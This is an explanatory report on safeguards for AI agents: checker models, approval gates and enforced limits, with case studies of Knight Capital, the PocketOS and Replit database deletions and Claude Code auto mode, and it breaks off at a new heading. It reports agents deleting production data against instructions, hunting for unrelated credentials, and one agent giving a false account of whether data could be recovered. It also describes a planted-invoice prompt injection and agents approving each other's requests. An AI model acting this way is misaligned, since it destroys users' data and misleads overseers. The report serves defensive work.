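# AI systems that check each other and limits on what AI may authorize, as organizational safeguards against harm

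## Why organizations check one AI with another and limit what it may authorize

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Organizations that use agents have two broad ways to keep a bad action from doing harm. They can have a second AI system review the agent's proposed actions, and they can set explicit limits on what any AI may do or approve on its own. Both ideas predate AI. Accounts departments have long required more than one person to complete a payment, and much of the vocabulary for controlling agents comes from bookkeeping and computer security.

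Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes what happened and repeats.

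Because of this loop, an agent's mistake can do harm before anyone catches it. A chatbot asked how to free up disk space may advise deleting a certain folder, and the user may notice in time that the folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts. An agent making the same mistake deletes the folder and moves on to its next step. As *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) puts it, an agent that errs "has already acted". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by Yoshua Bengio and a large team of experts, gives the same reason for treating agents as a heightened risk: people have more trouble stepping in before a failure does harm. How much harm an agent can do depends on its access, but access also makes it useful, so organizations face an awkward choice about how much to grant.

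### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's capability is what it is technically able to do, while its authority is what someone has given it the right to do or approve. If a company gives an agent the password to its bank account so that it can buy office supplies, the agent is able to empty the account but only has the authority to buy the supplies.

Among people, rules and professional habit separate being able to do something from being allowed to do it. An employee who knows the combination of the safe does not assume permission to open it. In software, somebody has to build in that separation. Where nobody does, systems "act to the limits of what they can do", write Bucci and Lu in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group. They add that human delegates could ask for clarification or decline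 when their limits were unclear, and that automated systems lack this judgment. That last claim is a little too strong for current agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which agents checked in with their users more often as tasks grew more complex. But an agent that often asks may still fail to ask when it matters, so the practical advice to spell out limits still holds.

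An authority limit is an explicit bound on what an agent may do or approve, such as a spending cap, a forbidden action or a required second approval. Bucci and Lu want authority to shrink as it passes down a chain of delegation. A manager who may spend $50,000 might let an agent spend $500, and the agent should be able to give a helper agent no more than that. Authority is separate from competence, so an agent can perform a task flawlessly without being authorized to do it. It can also do damage while staying well within its authority if the limit was set carelessly.

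### Two clerks and one payment

A supplier sends an invoice for $4,800. One clerk enters the payee, bank account and amount in the accounting software. A second clerk compares the entry with the invoice and releases the money. If the first clerk typed $48,000 by mistake, the second has a chance to notice before the money leaves. The first clerk would also need the second's cooperation to divert the payment to her own account.

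This is separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. The glossary entry *SoD*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar example, in which the person who authorizes a paycheck should not be able to prepare one. *Separation of Duties*, a compliance document from the Missouri Office of Administration, says the rule means that a fraudster has to find an accomplice and that errors become rarer. An organization can fix the roles in advance, so that nobody who enters payments ever releases them. It can also apply the rule to each action as it happens, as in the two-person rule, where any authorized employee may take the first step and any other authorized employee may take the next.

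The clerks also illustrate least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the access its task needs. The entering clerk's login cannot release a payment, her colleague's login cannot create or edit one, and neither login can open the payroll files. One definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which includes AI agents. Separation of duties depends on least privilege, because an entering clerk who knew her colleague's password could both enter and release a payment.

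In its companion report on agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* defines least privilege as the minimum access an agent needs for its current task. Under this definition, access changes with the task, and any increase needs explicit authorization. For example, an agent that has finished reading invoices and started drafting emails would lose access to the invoice folder.

Reid and colleagues think that organizations can extend both rules to agents instead of inventing new ones, but they list ways in which agents differ from staff. Agents work faster than people can review them. A flaw in one agent recurs in every copy of it. The threat of dismissal keeps some clerks honest but does not deter software. Separation of duties depends on people being unable to approve their own requests, but Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can do this by routing requests through each other.

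### Checkers and approval gates

A checker is an AI system that reviews another AI's proposed or completed actions. An approval gate holds an action until a person, a checker or a fixed rule allows it. A checker at a gate can prevent harm, while one that reads the logs afterward can only report it and perhaps stop it from spreading.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a design method for business agents, describes how a gate can work. The model proposes an action, and ordinary software outside the model classifies it as authorized, needing approval, or denied. If the action needs approval, the software halts the agent and saves its state until somebody decides. After a denial, the agent must stop or refer the matter upward, and it may not try again through another tool or agent. This rule blocks the route described in Jing's quotation.

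When an AI agent requests a payment, a second AI can read the invoice, the correspondence and the agent's task in seconds and judge whether they fit together. A person can also judge whether a payment makes sense, but not hundreds of times an hour. A fixed rule is quick and predictable, but it tests only what someone thought to write down, such as whether the payee is on a list. However, an AI checker can fail in ways that nobody predicted, and its errors may be correlated with those of the agent it reviews, meaning that the two make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

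Bucci and Lu distinguish systems that advise, which exercise no authority, from systems that execute. If a checker's approval releases money with no person in between, the checker has the authority to approve payments, even though it looks like an adviser. The organization therefore has to decide how far that authority reaches, just as it does for the agent that spends.

Checking can be one-way or mutual. In a one-way check, a checker reviews a worker, and the worker has no say over the checker. In a financial services example from Microsoft's guidance for companies, which Jing cites, one agent prepares transactions and another validates them, much like the two clerks. In a mutual check, each system reviews the other. For instance, two purchasing agents might both place orders, with each needing the other's approval. A mutual check ensures that somebody checks the checker, but each agent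 could also approve its partner's orders without scrutiny in exchange for the same treatment.

In most deployed systems, checking goes one way. The AI reviewers in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, review the working agent, which does not review them in return. Reid and colleagues found a similar pattern when they consulted companies in mid-2026. Few companies had deliberately connected agents to one another, and in those that had, work mostly passed from one agent to the next with little back-and-forth. This is weaker evidence about checkers, because they spoke to a selection of firms and were looking at hand-offs in general.

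### Limits in the instructions and limits in the system

Suppose a company decides that its purchasing agent may not spend more than $500 without a person's approval. It can write this limit into the agent's instructions, but then the limit works only if the model follows it. If the company sets the limit in the payment system instead, the system rejects any larger payment that lacks approval, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

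Jing writes, "A prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism." Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, make the same argument about agents that initiate payments. A model told to follow a policy can still bypass it if the same model controls the path to execution. Bucci and Lu describe the corresponding management error of assuming that a system will enforce a policy because someone has configured it with one.

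The difference matters most under prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads and meant to redirect it from its user's task. A dishonest supplier could add a line to an invoice, in white text on a white background, saying that the $500 cap does not apply today. The model receives both the company's instruction and the supplier's line as text, and it may follow the wrong one. The payment system doesn't read the invoice, so the line can't change the cap it enforces. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore requires access checks and approval gates to hold even when the model obeys planted text. Jing points out that an agent with a legitimate goal and trustworthy inputs may still try to delete a protected file or reuse an old approval, which is a reason to check its actions as well as what it reads.

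A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the computer system, that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach and which commands it can run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* summarizes work by Anthropic's engineers, who argue that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, because a hijacked agent can use whichever is unrestricted to escape the restriction on the other.

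Bucci and Lu want the system to check an agent's authority at the moment the agent acts, since a manager may have withdrawn that authority after the agent logged in. They also want the system to deny by default, so that a payment doesn't go through while the approval service is down.

Even an enforced limit stops only what it measures. Gong and colleagues note that ordinary access control determines whether an agent may use the payment system, but that an agent with permission can still propose the wrong amount or recipient. A cap of $500 per payment blocks a wrong amount above $500, but not ten payments of $499. Instructions are still useful because they can cover situations that no enforced limit does, but it would be unwise to rely on them to prevent a loss the company could not bear.

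### Misses and false alarms

Every check makes two kinds of mistake. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In a made-up example, a checker reviews 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 harmless. It gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks those above a threshold.

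| Setting | Dangerous actions blocked (of 10) | Harmless actions blocked (of 90) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block above 50 | 8 | 9 | 20% | 10% |
| Block above 30 | 9 | 20 | 10% | 22% |
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Moving the threshold from 50 to 30 catches one more dangerous action and stops eleven more harmless ones, because some harmless actions score as high as dangerous ones. Deleting an abandoned test database looks much like deleting the one that customers use, so a checker strict enough to stop the dangerous deletion will also stop some harmless ones. To catch more dangerous actions while stopping fewer harmless ones, the checker has to get better at distinguishing them, for example by seeing which database is live.

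Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. The setting that blocks nothing handles 90 of the 100 actions correctly, one more than the setting that blocks above 50.

Dangerous actions are also likely to be much rarer in ordinary work than one in ten. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 10% produces about 100 false alarms for each dangerous action. When every alarm goes to a person, the likely result is approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation prompts and start to approve actions without scrutiny, so the gate no longer works as a check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes, from modeling and not from studies of people, that a gate that refers more actions to a human reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer. However, a gate that is too lax lets dangerous actions through without human review.

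### Questions to put to each case

Companies and researchers describe these safeguards in very different terms, so asking the same questions about each makes them easier to compare. Who proposes the action? Who approves it, and is the approver actually separate from the proposer? Is the limit enforced by a sentence in the agent's instructions, a checker's judgment, or a system that rejects the action? What, if anything, did the company or researchers measure?

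Measurements of how well these safeguards work vary a great deal in quality. An incident can show exactly how a limit failed, but not how often limits fail. A laboratory test gives a miss rate for the attacks that the testers thought of. Records of daily use can give a decent false-alarm rate, because people can review the blocked actions. The miss rate in daily use is still hard to find, because nobody keeps a list of the dangerous actions that went through unnoticed.

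## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading limit that nothing enforced

On the morning of August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. The software contained no AI, but it acted on its own, faster than its owners could follow, and exceeded a position limit that Knight had set. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

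### One server out of eight

Knight accounted for about ten percent of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders from Knight's other systems and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS could split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, depending on where shares were available. A parent order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten child orders for 100 shares each, after which SMARS was supposed to stop.

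In July 2012 Knight was adding code to SMARS so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors that would start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. To switch on the new function, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting sent with an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. An order with the flag set to "yes" would start the new function on a server that had the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server that didn't.

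By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything started it.

Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, because Knight did not require a second technician to review the work. The SEC thought that "a simple double-check" could have averted the episode. That check would have been the two-clerk safeguard again, with one person installing the code and another comparing the servers.

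### Forty-five minutes

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began sending automated emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Before the market opened at 9:30, 97 of these emails had gone to a group of employees. They gave the firm almost an hour and a half of warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not look at them when they arrived.

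When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders in rapid succession after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

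In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than ten percent, so other investors traded at prices they otherwise would not have.

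### The $2 million limit

When Knight's systems could not match a trade to an unfilled customer order, they put it in a holding account called the 33 Account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which adds shares owned and shares sold short instead of letting them cancel out. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

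Exceeding the limit had no effect because Knight had not connected the 33 Account to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure. SMARS could keep adding to the position even after it was larger than Knight was willing to hold there.

Knight relied instead on PMON, a monitoring tool that displayed positions after the trades had gone through. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. However, PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to already know the account's $2 million limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. PMON also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. And since the 33 Account held positions from several sources, the staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

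Knight had other automatic checks, but most applied before orders reached SMARS. The 212 customer orders were normal, so those checks did not stop them. The error arose later, inside SMARS, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. One check did limit child orders to prices within 9.5 percent of the best market price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were.

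### The market access rule

A federal rule already required brokers to have the kind of control Knight lacked. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010 because it was worried about brokers that let customers trade under the broker's identity, in some cases without any checks before the orders reached an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to detect the problem, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that checks must happen before an order leaves the broker.

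The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to reject two kinds of order. The first would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The second looks like a mistake because its price or size is out of range or because it seems to duplicate another order. To apply the thresholds, the broker has to count an order before it trades. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these limits did not count orders that were in the market and had not yet traded, so a group could be committed to far more than its recorded position.

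These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own orders. Nor can a broker rely on a customer's assurance that it has limits, as the SEC understood some brokers were doing. The rule lets a broker delegate certain regulatory checks, but not the financial thresholds, to a customer that is a registered broker. The first broker remains responsible. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

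### A rule in force and a control in place

The rule began to apply on July 14, 2011, and its last requirements took effect on November 30, so the full rule had been in force for eight months when Knight's software failed. The SEC found that Knight's limits, written documents, reviews and signed certificate were all inadequate.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would breach a capital threshold | A limit on the 33 Account with no link to order entry |
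| Reject erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks before SMARS, but no adequate check on what left it |
| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| Review the controls regularly | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight's compliance department led an assessment in 2011 that concluded the firm satisfied the rule. The assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. PMON could pass such a test because it displayed positions, as Knight intended, but it could not stop an order. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, head of its market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

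The faulty certificate probably made less difference. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance. Even with the correct wording, the certificate would have been wrong.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

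More than a year after the loss, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Later cases show that even a limit that can block orders fails if it is set too high. According to an SEC announcement reprinted by Markets Media (2016), Merrill Lynch had such limits, but it set one at 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day. The SEC found that Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, still lists missing and unreasonable thresholds among its examiners' findings. It advises firms to test whether their blocks trigger.

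### Do pre-trade limits reduce errors?

A working limit would very likely have prevented most of Knight's loss. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), published two months later, suggests several limits that might have contained the loss, including a cap on the number of orders in a given period, a cap on losses and a "kill switch" to stop trading. But direct evidence of how much such limits reduce errors across the market is hard to find.

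Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology vendors. Every exchange and two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms they interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to trade faster. One firm added checks after such an incident, then had a second because somebody introduced a bug while fixing the code that caused the first. The interviews suggest that these failures were common, but they don't show whether firms with stricter limits had fewer of them.

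*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* examined Rule 15c3-5, which made credit and capital checks compulsory in November 2011. The checks slowed orders and drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. Liquidity improved because firms offering to buy and sell had more time to update their prices. This is a decent answer to the worry that checks harm a market by slowing it down, but the result concerns liquidity, not the number of erroneous orders.

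A different safeguard, which blocks trades too far from a stock's recent price on any US exchange, has a less encouraging record. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, used canceled trades as a proxy for clearly erroneous ones and found no overall reduction compared with an earlier system that paused trading after a large price move. This is weak evidence about brokers' own limits, because the price bands do not measure any one firm's exposure and the study compared them with another safeguard, not with having none.

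An error at Citigroup in London provides a rare measurement of how much each limit stopped. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the number into the wrong field and created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, blocks that the trader could not override stopped $248 billion of it. The trader overrode the other warnings, which appeared in a single list of 711 messages, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Other automatic controls suspended a further $163 billion after trading began. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and canceled the remaining orders, 14 minutes after trading began. The bank lost $48 million.

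The loss was small partly because the trading program was spreading the sales over the day. The FCA concluded that a hard cap on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a cap since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

AI agents most clearly resemble SMARS in that both act faster than people can review, though agents are usually slower than SMARS was. A preset cap that software enforces can keep up with either. Knight checked the orders going into SMARS but not those coming out, and an organization leaves the same gap if it vets the tasks people give an agent but not the actions the agent takes.

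Such a cap carries over almost unchanged to an agent that makes payments or trades, as in current proposals for AI agents in finance. It is much harder to apply to an agent's other actions. Every stock order names a stock, a quantity and whether to buy or sell, so a simple program can add up the orders and compare the total with a threshold. But an agent might also edit a file, email a customer and change a server's settings, and these actions have no common unit. A cap of 50 deletions a day would count a temporary file and a customer database as one deletion each. Repetition is also a poorer warning sign, since an agent may have a good reason to run the same test 50 times. An organization can cap what it can count, such as money spent or emails sent, but a person or another system has to judge what the other actions would do.

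SMARS also had only one kind of action, sending orders to trading venues, so a single check on outgoing orders could have covered everything it did. An AI agent often has several tools that can produce the same result, so a limit on its actions has to cover all of those tools.

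## PocketOS, 2026: an agent finds a credential with too much authority

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on something else when it deleted the company's live production database, which customers relied on. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but nothing enforced them, just as nothing had enforced Knight Capital's position limit.

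The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, published the day after the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, one day after an announcement that Railway made on April 23, which would be April 24. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing gives the same date. Some reports give "Friday, April 25", including an article reprinted as the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), but April 25 was a Saturday.

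### Nine seconds

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. According to Crane, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage that holds an application's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for software, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task.

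The agent then sent Railway a one-line command containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the ID of the production volume. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an IBM article based partly on an interview with Crane, reports that the staging and production volumes had the same name, which may be how the agent confused them. Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give it instructions, carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. By Crane's account, the database and its backups disappeared in nine seconds.

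Crane told Aquino that he was watching at his computer and realized something was wrong when he started getting texts about systems going down. Like the Knight employees with PMON on their screens, he could see what was happening, but the agent didn't have to wait for his approval at any step. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

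The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system was still billing them.

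### A token for web domains

PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove the web addresses of its services. The token also worked for everything else in the company's Railway account, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that he did not know this and would never have stored the token if he had.

An over-broad token like this one is dangerous because Railway's API checks whether a token is valid and what it permits, but not why its holder is using it. Abdelwahab points out that the agent got the same response an automated deployment script would have got. The agent was authorized to work on a task in staging, but the token gave it access to the whole account. The token was also long-lived, so it remained valid well after the job PocketOS had created it for.

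Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen something narrower. Crane says that every Railway token was in effect unlimited. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available, though he concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The types listed in Railway's *Public API*, its guide for programmers, lend some support to both:

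| Type of token | What it gives access to |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace |
| Project | One environment within one project |
| OAuth (for outside applications) | Whatever permissions the user approves |

The first three types limit where a token works but not which actions it allows. PocketOS could have limited a token to one environment but could not have created an ordinary token that could only manage domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a project token would have needed access to production and might have been able to delete the production volume.

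Anthropic had reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" when it released this model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. In the company's tests, according to The American Bazaar, the model had found and used access tokens that belonged to other users.

### Why the instructions did not stop it

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. One rule was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Crane calls the reply a confession and treats it as proof that the agent knew the rules and ignored them.

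The reply is weaker evidence than that. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. The reply does show that the model had access to the rules when it wrote the explanation, and Crane confirms that they resemble Cursor's standard instructions and his own project's rules.

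The quoted rule also had a gap, because it covered git, a program for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API instead. A person would understand that a rule against destroying code also forbids destroying the database, and the agent acknowledged this in its reply afterward. But a model that wrongly concludes that an action will affect only a test system may not see a reason to stop and ask.

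Crane writes that "both safeguards failed simultaneously", meaning Cursor's instructions and his own. Both were text given to the same model, so there was little reason to expect one to work when the other failed. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can block destructive commands, and a mode that restricts the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane cites a Cursor employee's admission in December 2025 that this mode had a critical bug. He does not say whether he was using the mode, or whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether an enforced control failed or was never switched on.

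### Recovery and a 48-hour delay

On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of its data back. Crane had believed the backups were gone because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He does not say which copy Railway used.

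Railway already waited 48 hours before destroying the data in a volume deleted through its dashboard, the website where people manage their accounts, and the customer could undo the deletion during that time. The API had no such delay. Railway added one within days, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains that a single command should not be enough to wipe a production database. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. For agents, Railway recommends a separate connection that uses short-lived tokens, limits the agent to the projects a user selects, and leaves no token on the user's disk.

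The changelog's reason why agents need such protection, that "a human hesitates before a bad command", is only partly true. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer described in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) how they had deleted a production volume with the same API command. Two volumes were in conflict, and the customer removed the wrong one. The post mentions no AI. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. Railway therefore had a warning, much as Knight did when test data got into live trading, but changed the API only after the larger incident.

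Those involved assign the blame differently. Euronews (2026) quotes Crane as blaming "systemic failures" that made the deletion "not only possible but inevitable", and in his post he holds both Cursor and Railway responsible. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's API needed to change but also points to the token's scope and to how an agent's interpretation of its task can drift. In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, asks why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a "circuit breaker". PocketOS had not knowingly given the agent those credentials, but it had left a token where the agent could read it. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part.

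Calling the incident "inevitable" goes too far, since the agent might have stopped at the mismatch and asked. But nothing could block the command once the agent sent it.

### Which controls would have prevented the deletion

Nobody has rerun the incident with different controls, so these judgments are analysis, not evidence.

If the token could only have managed domains, Railway would have rejected the command to delete the volume. However, the agent was searching for a credential that would let it delete a volume, and it might have found another.

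Keeping production credentials away from the agent would have been more reliable. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the token worked in both environments, so the separation did not restrict anyone who had it. If the agent had worked on a machine or in a sandbox with no production credentials, it would have had no token to send, however broad the tokens were elsewhere. The company would have had to manage its domains from somewhere else, which seems a minor inconvenience.

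Confirmation by another party could also have prevented the deletion, depending on who confirmed and what they saw. Crane suggests typing the volume's name, among other methods, but an agent can do that, so it would probably have failed. A message to Crane's phone would have been better, but since the two volumes shared a name, it would have needed to clearly identify this one as the production volume. The approver could also be a second AI, as in Claude Code. Any such step would cause problems for Railway's other customers, whose scripts rely on authenticated commands running immediately.

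With delayed deletion, the agent would still have deleted the volume, and PocketOS might still have gone offline for a while. But Crane noticed within minutes and could have restored the data himself, instead of waiting until Monday for Railway to recover it. Abdelwahab describes the aim as making "the destructive thing slow" and "the recoverable thing fast". A delay also lets customers' scripts run as before.

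Unlike narrow permissions, reversibility also protects against mistakes by people who are allowed to act. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on April 13 was allowed to delete volumes, so a narrower token would have made no difference, but a 48-hour delay would have saved the data. A delay helps only if somebody notices in time and the agent cannot shorten it, and it covers only the operations to which the provider applies it. In May 2026, after Railway's change, a customer posting as muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported replacing a volume by accident. According to the reply, the grace period applied to a deleted volume, but apparently not to one that the customer had wiped. Many things an agent might do, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, cannot be undone.

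Backups stored elsewhere would have limited the damage but not prevented the deletion. With a copy from early that morning, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings instead of working for a weekend without three months of them. Railway's *Backups* page still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to export their own copies and suggests storing them in a separate Railway bucket or with another provider. Another provider is safer against this kind of accident because a token for the whole Railway account might also be able to delete the bucket.

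### Replit, and why incidents give no failure rate

A well-known earlier case happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's production database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. In both this case and the PocketOS one, instructions did not prevent the deletion, and the data was later recovered. But Replit's agent did not have to search for a credential, because its normal work already gave it access to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which would prevent such a deletion, while Railway's main change made such a deletion reversible.

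Two such incidents, or even twenty, don't establish how often agents delete databases, because nobody knows how many times agents have worked with access to a production database without harming it. Twenty deletions would be a rate of one in 50,000 if agents had worked a million sessions with that access, but one in 50 million if they had worked a billion.

The number of failures is uncertain too. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about lost data, and publicity depends on more than the size of the loss. Crane's post made international news, while the customer who had lost a volume through the same command got one reply on a support forum. Reports can also count one event twice. Landes's *‘I Violated Every Principle’* lists Replit and SaaStr as similar incidents, although Lemkin's case involved both. Early entries may overstate the harm. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production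 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss" on the day Crane announced the recovery.

A test has a known number of attempts, so it can produce a failure rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates from a test of destructive actions in production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2 percent and Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent. These figures are good evidence that newer models did better on the same test. The testers chose situations in which a destructive mistake was possible, so the figures do not show how often these models would do something destructive in ordinary tasks.

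## Claude Code: an AI check in place of human approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before most commands and file edits. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether an action goes ahead. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview to customers on one business plan, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

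Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company suspected that many people no longer read them closely. Programmers who were tired of the prompts could use a sandbox, which needs new settings for each new capability and interferes with work that needs the network, or they could turn the prompts off without replacing them. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off.

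Anthropic also had accidents with its own agents. They had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. Anthropic blames overeagerness, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorized. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the start of the PocketOS incident, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking. Auto mode's rules call for blocking that search, but PocketOS's agent did not have this checker.

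### Which actions get a review

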